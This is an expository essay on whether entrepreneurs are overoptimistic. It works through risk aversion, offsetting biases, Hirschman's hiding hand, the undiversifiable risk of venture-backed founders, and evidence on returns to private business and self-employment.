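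People who enjoy risk or want to be their own boss may start a firm at poor odds without misjudging those odds. They could put its chance of success at 40 percent and open it anyway. Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship*, found that entrepreneurs saw themselves as less risk-averse than managers and employees did, though the contrast was less clear in experiments. Such self-descriptions are hard to interpret, because someone who underestimates a danger will feel brave about facing it. Founders can also misjudge how much they will enjoy independence. Researchers can test for this by comparing the well-being that newly self-employed people expect with what they later report, a question *Overoptimistic Entrepreneurs* (2017) takes up.

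A person can also have both a taste for risk and a real bias. Dawson and colleagues point to research on sensation seekers, who crave new experiences, will take risks to get them, and tend to underestimate risk. Sensation seekers' optimism would be an error, but it might not be why they start firms. If so, correcting their beliefs would do little to change how many firms they start.

#### Trying and quitting early

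Some founders start a firm to find out whether it will work. Suppose the firm in the earlier example has only a 30 percent chance of success, but the first year reveals whether it will bring in $160,000 or $10,000 every year. If it fails, the founder can return to the $70,000 job. Failure then means one year of low income, while success brings a higher income for as long as the firm lasts. Over ten years, with each year's income valued on the square-root scale, a realist should start the firm at any chance above about 11 percent, compared with about 55 percent for a single year with no way back. At a 30 percent chance, seven in ten of these founders would be back in their jobs after a year without having made a mistake in starting the firm.

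High rates of early closure don't establish bias. Dawson and colleagues suggest that it may be a sign of error that 30 percent of people who enter self-employment in Britain leave within a year, but experimentation would explain this equally well. Founders' stated odds of success and the timing of their exit are more informative. A founder who is experimenting can admit that the firm will probably fail, and will stop when the bad news is clear. Most of Cooper's owners, by contrast, thought success was likely. Thomas Åstebro and colleagues (2007) found that inventors persisted even after credible outside advice to give up, although inventors may be an unusual group.

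#### Learning from disappointing jobs

Dawson and colleagues use a simple example to show how rational learning can look like optimism. Half of workers would earn 100 in a job and half would earn 50, but all would expect to earn 60 in self-employment. At first nobody knows which group they are in, so everyone forecasts the average of 75 and takes a job. The low earners then discover that they earn only 50 and become self-employed. A researcher looking back finds that the future self-employed had overestimated their pay as employees by 25, although everyone had forecast rationally.

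In this example, future founders have worse results than other employees but the same forecasts. In the British data, future founders also made higher forecasts than other employees, so learning can't be the whole explanation. Employees who said they wanted to start a business within a year were also more optimistic than other employees. They stated this wish in the same interview as their forecast, so later disappointment can't have caused it.

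#### Rough estimates and selection

Even if people judge their chances correctly on average, those who start firms can still be too hopeful. Suppose 300 people consider starting the same kind of firm, and each has a 50 percent chance of success. They can only estimate this roughly, so 100 of them arrive at 35 percent, 100 at 50 percent and 100 at 65 percent. The average estimate is correct, but only the last group's is above the 55 percent needed to leave a $70,000 job for the one-year gamble. A survey of the founders would find that they expected a 65 percent chance of success and that half of them failed.

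To test for this selection effect, researchers would need to question people who considered starting a firm and decided against it. If selection were the whole explanation, those people would underrate their chances. Cooper's survey covered only owners, and the people in Cassar's study were already trying to start a firm, so selection may account for part of the gap in both. Selection is a weaker explanation for the British results, because future founders were already too hopeful about their finances while they were still employees, often years before they left their jobs.

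Each of the hundred founders in the example is still $7,500 worse off. A realist who knew how rough such estimates were would have lowered the estimate from 65 percent to 50 and kept the job. But the people who estimated 35 percent were wrong by just as much in the other direction. If founders look optimistic because of selection, the people who stay out have no excess optimism to offset their caution, and may be too pessimistic as well as too cautious.

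## Testing whether optimism offsets a person's other errors

Founders' optimism can only offset an error if they also make one in the opposite direction, and the usual candidate is excessive caution.

### Timid choices and bold forecasts

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, traced excessive caution and excessive hope to the same habit of treating each problem as unique. People are too timid when they consider a risk alone, because they overlook how far gains and losses would average out over the many risks they will take in the years ahead. They are too bold in their forecasts when they focus on their own plan and neglect what happened to similar ones.

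The economist Paul Samuelson gave a famous example of this timidity in 1963. He had offered a colleague a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but would accept a hundred such tosses. The hundred tosses would earn $5,000 on average, and the colleague would end up with less money only after losing at least 67 of them (Rabin and Bazerman 2019). *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* argues that the colleague should accept the single toss too, because it is one of thousands of risky financial decisions in a lifetime.

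Most people find this harder to see than Samuelson's colleague did. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler offered students a set of 150 gambles that would earn $6 in total on average, with a 1 in 300 chance of losing money overall. Only 49 percent accepted, and on average the students guessed that the chance of a loss was 1 in 4. When participants saw a picture of the possible results, 90 percent accepted.

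To illustrate bold forecasts, Kahneman recalled in *Beware the 'inside view'* a team that set out in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment for Israeli high schools. After a year of Friday meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and felt it was making good progress. A forecast from the inside view extrapolates that progress to the remaining chapters and leaves out whatever has delayed other teams, because none of that is in the plan.

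The two errors push in opposite directions, but nothing in this account implies that they are equal in size. Timidity does the most harm when a person faces many small risks, whereas boldness depends on having a plan. Someone who buys an extended warranty is timid and has no plan. Someone who opens a restaurant has a detailed plan and faces one large risk that may never average out over their lifetime. The errors can therefore occur in different decisions and cause harm in each without offsetting each other.

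### Correcting one error at a time

When both errors affect the same decision, correcting only one can make things worse. For example, training optimistic but timid founders to forecast accurately might leave them too cautious. Besharov (2004), in *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, applied the theory of second best to this problem. The article begins with a friend who keeps overestimating their exam results and business prospects. Besharov calls this error overconfidence, but it is optimistic bias in the sense used here. Correcting it may harm the friend if they have other biases.

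In Besharov's model, a person decides how much effort to put into a project today for a benefit tomorrow. This person overestimates what effort achieves, gives too little weight to the future, and feels regret or self-satisfaction about the effort itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the right amount of work is 60 hours. Optimism raises the person's effort by half, impatience then cuts it by half, and fear of regret raises it by a third, which brings it back to 60 hours. Curing only the optimism would reduce the work to 40 hours. If an adviser who didn't know about the regret cured both the optimism and the impatience, the person would work 80 hours. Besharov concludes that even correcting every known bias has ambiguous effects if there are others.

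Besharov cites a less artificial example, suggested by Matthew Rabin. People who tend to save too little may also overestimate how much they will need to spend in retirement. They may then save about the right amount, and an adviser who corrects only their estimate of retirement spending will make them poorer in old age.

An ambiguous result, though, supports leaving a bias alone no more than it supports correcting it. The example comes to 60 hours only because its numbers were chosen to give that result. Besharov suggests that a biased person may still end up making good decisions if good decisions tend to survive and bad ones do not. That is plausible for choices people make every week and can learn from. But most people start a firm once or twice, if at all, which leaves little opportunity for experience to correct a harmful mix of biases.

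### A gamble that optimism corrects exactly

How much optimism would it take to offset a given amount of caution? Consider a gamble that wins $150 or loses $100, and a person who feels losses twice as strongly as gains. If *p* is the chance of winning, then

average payoff = 150*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 40 percent;

felt payoff = 150*p* − 200(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above about 57 percent.

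When the chance of winning is between 40 and 57 percent, the gamble makes money on average, but this person refuses it. If they also overrate the chance of winning by 17 points, a true 40 percent looks like 57, and they accept exactly the gambles that make money on average.

The correction works only for someone who feels the losses. A person who bets with someone else's money may feel them much less, and then optimism has nothing to offset. If the true chance of winning is 30 percent, this person believes it is 47 percent and expects to gain about $18, but the gamble loses $25 on average.

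| True chance of winning | Average payoff | Realist who feels losses double | Optimist who feels losses double | Optimist with someone else's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | −$25.00 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| 45 percent | $12.50 | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| 60 percent | $50.00 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Optimism can help even if it doesn't exactly offset the person's other error. With 5 points of optimism, they still refuse good gambles with a true chance between 40 and 52 percent. With 30 points, they accept bad ones between 27 and 40 percent. If every chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally common, their wrong decisions cost an average of $3.67 per gamble with no optimism, $1.84 with 5 points and $2.07 with 30. Beyond about 34 points, twice the ideal amount, they would do better with no optimism. That limit is lower if bad gambles outnumber good ones, as they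 may among business ideas.

The right amount of optimism also depends on the prize. The next table keeps the possible loss at $100.

| Prize | Chance at which the gamble breaks even | Chance a person who feels losses double requires | Optimism that corrects the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50.0 percent | 66.7 percent | 16.7 points |
| $150 | 40.0 percent | 57.1 percent | 17.1 points |
| $300 | 25.0 percent | 40.0 percent | 15.0 points |
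| $1,000 | 9.1 percent | 16.7 percent | 7.6 points |

Seventeen percentage points of optimism is therefore far too much for a long shot. Someone who overrates every chance by that much would take the $1,000 gamble even when the true chance of winning is 1 percent, and would lose $89 on average.

But optimism may not add the same number of points to every chance. If it doubled the odds instead, it would cancel a doubled weight on losses whatever the prize. Doubling the odds turns a 40 percent chance (2 to 3) into 57 percent (4 to 3). Burgh and Melo (2025), in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, propose another form, in which an optimist ignores some share of the worst outcomes and averages the rest. An optimist who ignores the worst 30 percent of outcomes sees a 40 percent chance as 4 in 7, or 57 percent again. For the $1,000 prize, the same person sees the break-even chance of 9 percent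 as 13 percent, and so remains slightly too cautious. All three kinds of optimist behave alike when the prize is $150 but very differently when the venture is unlikely to succeed. Researchers can't distinguish them with a survey that reports only founders' average optimism.

### Whether caution is an error

This assumes that the doubled weight on losses is a mistake. Economists have traditionally treated attitudes to risk as tastes that nobody else is entitled to correct. Rabin and Bazerman accept that people should follow their real preferences, but argue that caution usually fails to serve those preferences when the stakes are modest.

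One of their arguments comes from two choices that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put on the same sheet. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000, and 84 percent of participants took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000, and 87 percent took the gamble. Together, the popular answers give a 25 percent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The unpopular answers give the same chances of gaining $250 and losing $750, so they are $10 better in either case. When Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker later offered people the two combinations directly, for smaller stakes, nobody chose the worse one, which makes it hard to treat the popular answers as a real preference.

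The founder from the earlier sections shows why the size of the stakes matters. On the square-root scale, risk lowers the firm's value by $22,500, enough to keep a sensible person in a $70,000 job. But suppose someone with $70,000 and the same taste for risk is offered an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. The average gain is $25, and risk lowers the gamble's value by about 6 cents. Ordinary risk aversion can therefore explain why someone turns down the firm, but not why they turn down the small gamble.

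Dislike of losing might explain it, and that dislike may be real. Rabin and Bazerman cite Botond Köszegi and Rabin's argument that unhappiness at bad news can account for much of the caution we observe, without anyone making a mistake. A driver who would be miserable all holiday without full insurance on a rental car may be right to buy it. In the gamble above, someone with a 45 percent chance of winning gains $12.50 on average, but if a lost dollar hurts twice as much as a gained dollar pleases, the gamble feels like an average loss of $42.50. Optimism that persuades this person to accept makes them richer on average but worse off. Besharov has a similar doubt about regret. The model leaves regret out of welfare, but Besharov concedes that ignoring the distress it causes is questionable, whereas someone who overestimates the results of effort is wrong.

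Benartzi and Thaler's picture helps separate the two explanations because it changed what people understood without changing how they felt about losing. The jump in acceptance from 49 to 90 percent therefore suggests that most refusals came from misunderstanding. But the experiment involved small sums and many repetitions. Rabin and Bazerman make an exception for life-changing risks, and for many people starting a firm is one. The evidence that caution is a mistake is thus strongest for small, frequent risks and weaker for putting one's livelihood into a single business, where a founder has good reason to be careful.

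### Confidence as a remedy for weak motivation

Optimism might offset a different error, the tendency to put off work whose rewards come later. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) model a person who plans a task, later decides whether to do it, and then learns whether it succeeded. If the effort costs *c*, success is worth *V*, the chance of success is *p*, and ordinary discounting is left out, the person plans to work whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. When the time comes, the cost is immediate and the person gives the later reward only a fraction *β* of its proper weight, so they work only if *βpV* is greater than *c*.

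Say the effort lowers utility by 30, success raises it by 100 and *β* is 0.6. The task is worth planning at any chance of success above 30 percent, but the person will only do it if they believe the chance is above 50 percent. Someone who correctly believes their chance is 40 percent plans the task and then abandons it. If they believed it was 55 percent, they would carry it out. Someone with the same belief but a true chance of 10 percent would also carry it out, and would waste the effort.

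Because of this trade-off, people may prefer not to find out how able they are. Suppose someone knows only that their chance of success is 20, 45 or 90 percent, each equally likely. The average is about 52 percent, so they do the work, which is worth 21.7 on average by the standards of the original plan. If they learned their true chance, they would work only if it was 90 percent, and the average value would fall to 20, so they are better off not knowing. If the possibilities were instead 10, 45 and 100 percent, the average chance would be the same, but learning the true chance would raise the average value from 21.7 to 23.3, because it would prevent a larger waste of effort when the chance of success is lowest.

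This person is not biased, since 52 percent is the right estimate given what they know. Bénabou and Tirole get closer to optimistic bias by letting people forget bad news about themselves. In this version of the model, most people can overrate their ability. But forgetting also does harm, because people know roughly how selective their memories are. Someone who never remembers criticism can't be sure they received only praise, so people with real ability doubt themselves and do too little.

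Whether people benefit from forgetting bad memories depends on how often they face tasks hard enough to discourage even someone who has none. If such tasks are rare, self-doubt does little harm and the added motivation is worth having, but if they are common, being honest with oneself is better. If forgetting takes no effort and all levels of difficulty up to some maximum are equally likely, self-deception always does more harm than good, though people may still practise it.

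Confidence can also make weak motivation worse. A student who needs only a pass may work less after deciding that the exam will be easy. Bénabou and Tirole's main argument requires that ability and effort reinforce each other, so that people who believe they are capable expect more from their work.

The model doesn't measure how large these effects are. Bénabou and Tirole quote a review of psychological research, which found that people with high self-esteem persist more after an initial failure, but also persist at tasks that nobody could solve. The experiments on optimism mentioned earlier found no significant gain in performance. A founder's confidence might help to get the product finished, but the founder has to be confident earlier, when deciding whether to leave a job, and confidence can distort that decision.

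### Hidden difficulties and hidden ingenuity

The economist Albert Hirschman proposed that two errors about the same project can offset each other. The main example in *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) is a paper mill on the Karnaphuli river in what was then East Pakistan. The mill opened in 1953 and got about 85 percent of its raw material from local bamboo. Several years later the bamboo flowered, which it does only once every 50 to 70 years, and died. The managers imported pulp at some expense, set up an organization to collect bamboo from villages across the province, and began testing other fast-growing plants. The planners had overestimated the bamboo supply but also underestimated the alternatives.

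Hirschman argued that this was more than luck. Creativity always comes as a surprise, so people can't count on it and avoid any task that plainly requires it. They therefore underestimate what they can solve. If they underestimate the difficulties to about the same extent, they will attempt tasks they can do but would otherwise not dare to try. Hirschman called this the hiding hand, because it hides the difficulties until people are committed.

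In Hirschman's account, people look hardest for a solution after they have put money, effort and prestige into a project, so the trouble must not come too early. The same commitment can also make people keep spending on a failing project. Hirschman acknowledged this, writing that a Ugandan power station's survival through many lean years did not vindicate the original investment.

The idea that optimism offsets other errors is hard to apply to founders, because they overestimated their own abilities in the tests described earlier. This doesn't settle the matter, since performance on a test is different from ingenuity in a crisis. But if founders overrate both their own skill and the ease of the task, the second error adds to the first instead of offsetting it.

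#### The test on completed projects

Hirschman's evidence for the hiding hand came from eleven projects. Flyvbjerg tested the principle on a larger set in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016). If the principle held, he reasoned, benefits would exceed their forecasts by more than costs did. Instead, the average project had substantially higher costs and substantially lower benefits than planned. Flyvbjerg also accused Hirschman of choosing projects for their success. Cass Sunstein, who had praised the hiding hand in a 2015 foreword to Hirschman's book, then co-wrote *The principle of the malevolent hiding hand* (2017) with Flyvbjerg. They found that Hirschman's pattern was rare and that a malevolent version, in which optimistic planners overlook both high costs and low benefits, was common.

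Several writers defended Hirschman. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called Flyvbjerg's test a straw man. A project can go over budget and still succeed, and Ika argued that the test left out unintended effects, lifetime costs and benefits, and the problem-solving that mattered most to Hirschman. In a sample of 161 World Bank-funded projects, Ika found that the hiding hand prevailed. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, blamed the statistical method rather than the principle. *The Hiding Hand* (2018) accepted that Hirschman argued his case badly but defended much of his underlying approach.

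In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg agreed that the hiding hand exists and said it occurs in one project in five. The remaining disagreement was partly about whether Hirschman had meant that projects typically work this way. Welfare depends more on the total across projects than on the typical project, because one great success could outweigh four modest failures. It also depends on whether ignorance changed the decision to start a project, and comparing overruns is a poor way to judge that. The three invented projects below, with figures in millions of dollars, show why. Planners start a project if they expect its benefits to exceed its costs.

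| Project | Forecast cost and benefit | Actual cost and benefit | Would knowing the true cost have stopped it? | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mill | 100 and 120 | 150 and 155 | Yes | Gain of 5 |
| Railway | 100 and 120 | 150 and 110 | Yes | Loss of 40 |
| Dam | 100 and 200 | 150 and 180 | No | Gain of 30 |

Only the mill is a case of beneficial ignorance. Its costs exceeded the forecast by 50 and its benefits by only 35, so a comparison of overruns would count it as evidence against Hirschman. The dam succeeded despite going over budget, but planners with accurate forecasts would have built it anyway. Anyone who counts successful projects, as Ika did, can therefore credit the hiding hand with results that didn't depend on it.

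Flyvbjerg's finding about benefits is more damaging to the hiding hand than the comparison of overruns. Knowing the true cost would stop a project only if that cost exceeded the forecast benefit, and the project would be worthwhile only if the actual benefit exceeded the true cost. So when benefits fall short of the forecast, either ignorance of the cost made no difference or the project lost money. Neither case fits the hiding hand, provided that the figures include all the benefits, which Ika disputes.

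Both sides' evidence comes from large public projects, not from people risking their own money. Flyvbjerg names deliberate misrepresentation by promoters as one reason these projects' cost forecasts are too low. Hirschman also described promoters who passed off new schemes as copies of proven ones. A promoter who knows the real cost has no optimistic bias, though officials who believe the forecast may become too optimistic.

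### When two errors cancel

Optimism offsets another error only if both affect the same decision, push it in opposite directions and are of similar size. The first condition is easy to overlook because a person who is bold about one thing and timid about another can seem balanced. Rabin and Bazerman warn managers against balancing recklessness in one part of a company with caution in another, since the company is likely to lose money without getting rid of the risk. Similarly, a founder who overrates a restaurant and timidly keeps the rest of their savings in cash has made a bad investment and also earns too little on the savings.

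The second condition requires evidence of each error that is independent of the decision itself. Collins (2018), in *Opposing biases*, points out that anyone who can invoke both loss aversion and overconfidence can explain almost anything after the fact. They can blame overconfidence when a gamble turns out badly and loss aversion when someone declines to gamble. Similarly, a successful founder's optimism will always seem to have corrected some hidden caution unless someone has measured that caution separately.

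Figures from earlier sections allow a rough check on whether the two errors are similar in size. The prize people ask for before risking $100 on a coin toss implies that they weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, and doubling the odds of success would offset this. The owners in Cooper's survey put their chances at 81 percent when about 63 was realistic, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. With the $150 gamble, a person with this much optimism and a doubled weight on losses would accept any true chance above about 34 percent. The correct threshold is 40 percent, so this person comes much closer to it than a realist with the same weight on losses, who would require 57.

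The forecasts in Cassar's study, 81 percent against an actual 48 percent, overstate the odds by a factor of about 4.6. Someone that optimistic would accept the gamble at any chance of success above about 22 percent, a threshold about as far below the correct one as the realist's is above it. Optimism of this size replaces one error with another about as large, whereas the optimism in Cooper's figures improves the decision.

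Both calculations make assumptions that favor optimism. They treat all the extra weight on losses as a mistake, and they combine founders' optimism, measured in surveys, with a loss weight estimated for people in general from small coin tosses. Founders describe themselves as less risk-averse than other people. If they feel losses less than most people do, they have less caution to correct, and the same optimism overcorrects by more. Testing whether the two errors cancel would require measuring both in the same people before they decide whether to start a firm.

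## Measuring the risk that entrepreneurs cannot diversify

The risk-sharing claim assumes that sensible people turn down good ventures because they would have to bear too much of the risk alone. In the earlier example, swapping shares in one another's firms made each of a hundred founders about $22,000 better off, but real founders rarely make such swaps.

### Why founders keep the risk

One reason is that the odds may depend on how hard the founder works. Suppose the even odds in the example require long hours that are as unpleasant as losing $10,000, and the chance of success without those hours is only 35 percent. A founder who owns the whole firm will work them, because they raise its average earnings by $22,500. But a founder who holds 1 percent of each of a hundred firms would gain only $225 from the same hours, and so won't work them. If all hundred founders do this, their average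 income falls from $85,000 to $62,500, and they would have been better off in their $70,000 jobs. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to make less effort when others bear the consequences.

Founders also know things about their firms that investors don't. Imagine two founders whose firms look alike to investors. One knows that their firm has an even chance of success, so it is worth $85,000 on average. The other knows that the chance is 20 percent, so it is worth $40,000. Both will say they have the good firm, but investors can trust a founder who keeps 82 percent and sells the other 18 percent at the good firm's price. With the square-root taste for risk used earlier, that deal would be worth only about $39,700 to the founder of the poor firm, who does better by selling all of it for $40,000. Hayne Leland and David Pyle made this argument in 1977. The signal works because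 holding the stake is costly. The good founder values the deal at about $71,800, which is enough to leave the job but $13,200 less than if investors could see the firm's quality.

Insurance against failure has two problems. Founders who expected to fail would be the keenest to buy it, which economists call adverse selection, and anyone who had bought it would have less reason to work. Hall and Woodward (2008), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, conclude that these problems rule out any kind of insurance for founders backed by venture capital. Experiments that insure entrepreneurs test how widely that conclusion applies.

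Venture capital spreads investors' risk but not founders'. A venture fund buys stakes in many young companies, mostly with money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy people who also have other investments, so one failure hardly affects them. The founder has only one company, and the usual contract adds to the founder's risk because investors recover a specified sum before the founder receives anything. If investors have a $20 million claim and the company sells for $18 million, the founder gets nothing.

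The contract also keeps the founder's salary low, partly to deter people who don't believe in their own ideas. An optimist with a poor idea would accept the low salary as readily as a realist with a good one. Hall and Woodward can easily imagine a compromise with a higher salary and a cap on the founder's payout, but they believe such contracts are rare.

### What the risk costs a venture-backed founder

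Economists usually measure risk aversion with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It is zero for someone who cares only about the average outcome, one half for the square-root founder, and one for someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. Many economists treat two as normal. The table shows how much an even chance of $160,000 or $10,000 is worth to people with different coefficients, with no savings and with $100,000 saved.

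| Coefficient | Certainty equivalent, no savings | Certainty equivalent, $100,000 in savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $85,000 | $85,000 |
| 0.5 | $62,500 | $77,100 |
| 1 | $40,000 | $69,100 |
| 2 | $18,800 | $54,600 |

Savings make the gamble more attractive because failure no longer leaves the person poor.

Hall and Woodward applied the same reasoning to 20,961 American companies that had received venture capital since 1987, the great majority of such companies. By the time of the study, 2,010 had gone public, 5,329 had been bought and 3,180 had definitely ended with nothing for their founders. Another 3,904 had gone more than five years without new funding, and Hall and Woodward counted these as worthless too. The remaining 6,538 had not yet reached an outcome, so the estimates for each age use only companies old enough to have reached that age.

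On these estimates, 73 percent of companies pay their founders nothing. About 2.4 percent pay their founders more than $100 million, and these companies account for over half of all the money founders receive. The big successes tend to come quickly, while many of the companies that pay nothing last for years.

To value this gamble, Hall and Woodward used a dynamic program, a method that breaks a long series of decisions into one decision per year. The founder in their main case starts with $1 million in savings and earns $150,000 a year at the startup. Each year the founder chooses how much to spend, without being able to borrow against a future fortune. The company then either continues or reaches its end, with a probability that depends on its age. If it ends, the founder collects a payoff drawn from the historical record and takes a job at $300,000 a year. The value of being a founder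 in any given year is therefore

satisfaction from this year's spending + (chance of continuing × value of continuing + chance of ending × average value after the end), with everything in the brackets discounted by one year.

Hall and Woodward calculated the value of founding a venture-backed company by working backward from the last possible year to the first. They then compared it with the value of holding a $300,000 job from the start. The difference is the most that a person with that job would pay for the chance to found such a company.

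| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | $1 million in savings | $5 million | $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.4 million | $4.4 million | $4.4 million |
| 0.9 | $1.2 million | $1.6 million | $2.3 million |
| 2 | $0.2 million | $0.6 million | $1.3 million |

For someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of two and $1 million in savings, risk reduces the opportunity's value by about 94 percent. With savings below about $0.7 million, the same person is better off keeping the job. If the job pays $600,000 a year, the opportunity is worth minus $1.7 million to a person with $1 million in savings. If it pays $2 million a year, even someone indifferent to risk is better off keeping it.

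The loss is so large because most of the money arrives when the founder is already rich and another dollar matters little. In the main case, the founder would value a small extra claim at only 9 to 22 cents if it paid a dollar on average next year, in proportion to the company's payoff. A diversified investor would pay much more for such a claim, so both sides could gain from a trade if moral hazard and adverse selection did not prevent it.

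The published article, Hall and Woodward (2010), reports that founders receive an average of $5.8 million in cash at exit. This figure is not directly comparable with the $4.4 million in the table, which is discounted and net of the salary that the founder gives up. Almost three-quarters of founders receive nothing at exit, and a few receive more than a billion dollars. For a founder with a risk-aversion coefficient of two, the opportunity is again worth only slightly more than zero.

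People who take an opportunity worth about zero are not necessarily mistaken. Hall and Woodward suggest that founders may be richer than other people, less risk-averse, fonder of running a company or too optimistic about their products, and their data can't separate these explanations. The calculation begins when a company obtains venture funding, so it leaves out people who gave up a salary to look for funding and never found it, for whom the gamble was worse.

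#### When the salary rises

Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2019), in *Founder-CEO Compensation and Non-Diversifiable Risk*, challenged the assumption that a founder earns $150,000 throughout. In 2015 and 2017 surveys of pay at venture-backed technology companies, chief executives earned on average less than $115,000 in cash before their company had revenue, nearly $250,000 once it had revenue of up to $10 million, and $450,000 when revenue passed $50 million. Within three years of starting, 80 percent of founding chief executives had either left or reached the milestones at which pay rises.

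When Ewens and colleagues put this pay into Hall and Woodward's model, founding a company became worthwhile for nearly everyone with ordinary risk aversion. They estimated that fewer than 1 percent of the population would lose by founding one, probably young people who earned over $350,000 and had not yet saved much. On this account, people with ordinary risk aversion would found venture-backed companies even without optimism.

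A few hundred thousand dollars in salary can matter even next to payoffs in the millions, because the salary arrives in the years when the founder's savings are running out and continues even if the shares turn out to be worthless. Hall and Woodward's own figures support this. In their model, a founder whose company has gone nine years without an outcome would do better to leave, but a raise of at most $19,000 a year would be enough to make staying worthwhile.

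The result comes from a draft and applies to founders who run their companies, so co-founders in other roles may fare differently. A later version, *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship* (Ewens, Nanda and Stanton, 2020), puts more emphasis on how long a startup takes to develop its first product, because founders' pay rises substantially after that. A founder who expects to spend eight years developing a drug would therefore bear much more risk than one who can sell an app within months.

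### Whether owners are paid for bearing risk

Venture capital makes up less than 1 percent of the value of private companies in the United States, according to Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen's *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment* (2002). Most business owners have put their own money into something more ordinary. If they are realistic and dislike risk, we would expect them to earn more on average than people with safer options.

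The economist Barton Hamilton reported in 2000 that the median self-employed person in a 1984 American survey could expect to earn about 35 percent less over time than in a job. Self-employed earnings also varied more from person to person. Hamilton took this as evidence that people accept lower pay in return for benefits such as independence. The difference in average earnings was less clear because it depended on how income was measured.

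Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen studied the returns on owners' investments in private companies, using surveys of household wealth from 1989 to 1998 and national accounts going back to 1952. About 75 percent of private business wealth belonged to households with at least half their net worth in private businesses, and these owners typically held most of that wealth in a single company where they also worked. Only about 34 percent of private firms survived ten years. Yet private companies as a whole returned no more than the stock market, where investors can spread their risk across many companies.

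If a shop earns $80,000 and its owner could earn $70,000 elsewhere, only $10,000 is a return on the owner's capital. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen adjusted their measure of returns for this, and for taxes, unreported income, and the birth and death of firms. They cited estimates that an investor who concentrates so much wealth in one company should require between 5 and 20 percentage points a year more than the stock market pays, and they used 10 for rough calculations. They called the absence of this extra return a private equity premium puzzle, where "private equity" means a share in any company that is not on the stock market. Overoptimism was one of five explanations they considered, along with tolerance of risk, additional financial benefits, nonfinancial benefits, and a taste for small chances of very large gains.

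The puzzle depended heavily on data from the 1990s. In *The Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited*, Kartashova (2011) repeated the calculation and extended it to 2007. The table gives average annual returns.

| Years | Private companies | Stock market | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–92 | 9.6 percent | 11.0 percent | −1.4 points |
| 1993–95 | 15.4 percent | 14.5 percent | 0.9 points |
| 1996–98 | 21.4 percent | 24.5 percent | −3.1 points |
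| 1999–2001 | 23.5 percent | −0.4 percent | 23.9 points |
| 2002–04 | 18.0 percent | 6.0 percent | 12.0 points |
| 2005–07 | 22.3 percent | 10.2 percent | 12.1 points |

Private companies kept earning about the same return after the stock market fell. The published article, Kartashova (2014), adds that the returns on private companies and the stock market were much closer in 2008–2010, and supports the main results with aggregate data going back to the 1960s.

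Owners therefore seem to earn a premium, but it may still be too small for the risk. Over the 18 years in the table, private companies returned about 7.5 points a year more than the stock market, less than the 10 points that Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen thought necessary. Without Kartashova's last adjustment, for mergers and acquisitions, the premium is only about 4 points. Owners' wealth also had not become less concentrated. In 2007, households with more than half their net worth in private companies held 79 percent of all private company wealth.

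The surveys also rely on owners to say what their companies would sell for. An optimistic owner may name too high a price, but this doesn't necessarily inflate the return. If owners exaggerate by 20 percent every year, the percentage growth in value stays the same, and profits look smaller relative to the money invested.

#### Earnings that owners don't report

Owners may also earn more than they report. One way to check is to look at their spending. If employees who earn $65,000 buy a certain amount of food, and a self-employed family of the same size buys as much while reporting $50,000, the family has probably underreported its income. This method assumes that the two families have similar tastes and expectations, but an optimist who expects to be rich next year may spend more today.

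Tax audits measure unreported income more directly. The official US national accounts use them to estimate how much income is missing from tax returns. *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship* (Bhandari, Kass and colleagues, 2024) takes estimates from these accounts, which imply that sole proprietors and partners leave out 46 percent of their true income. For owners of S corporations, whose profits are taxed on the owners' own returns, the figure is 14 percent. Employees have much less opportunity to underreport because their employer reports their wages. But they receive benefits that don't count as wages, such as health insurance, and these average 23.5 percent of total compensation. A fair comparison of entrepreneurs' and employees' incomes has to include both unreported income and benefits.

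#### What tax records add

Bhandari and colleagues used tax and Social Security records covering about 80 million Americans from 2000 to 2015. Surveys like those earlier researchers used include few of the highest earners and often cap the incomes they record. The spread of annual incomes suggests that these limitations matter little for employees but a great deal for business owners.

| Annual income, 2012 dollars | Self-employed | Employees |
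|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $5,900 | $14,000 |
| Median | $29,000 | $41,400 |
| Average | $88,600 | $56,400 |
| 90th percentile | $193,300 | $100,100 |

The median self-employed person earned less than the median employee, but average earnings were far higher among the self-employed. People who tried self-employment earned about the same as similar employees at 25, but $134,000 at 55, compared with $79,000 for the employees. Some of this difference may reflect talent, since people who became self-employed had usually earned more in their previous jobs than similar people who switched later.

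Among people who were self-employed for at least 12 of the 16 years, 57 percent reported earning less than employees with the same education, skills, industry and family circumstances. These lower earners received only 16 percent of the group's total income. When Bhandari and colleagues corrected sole proprietors' incomes for underreporting, the share earning less fell to 37 percent. Underreporting can therefore explain some, but not all, of the apparent sacrifice.

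Self-employed incomes are also much less steady. At age 35, one self-employed person in ten saw their income fall by more than 53 percent in a year, and one in ten saw it rise by more than 115 percent. For employees, the figures were 24 percent and 44 percent.

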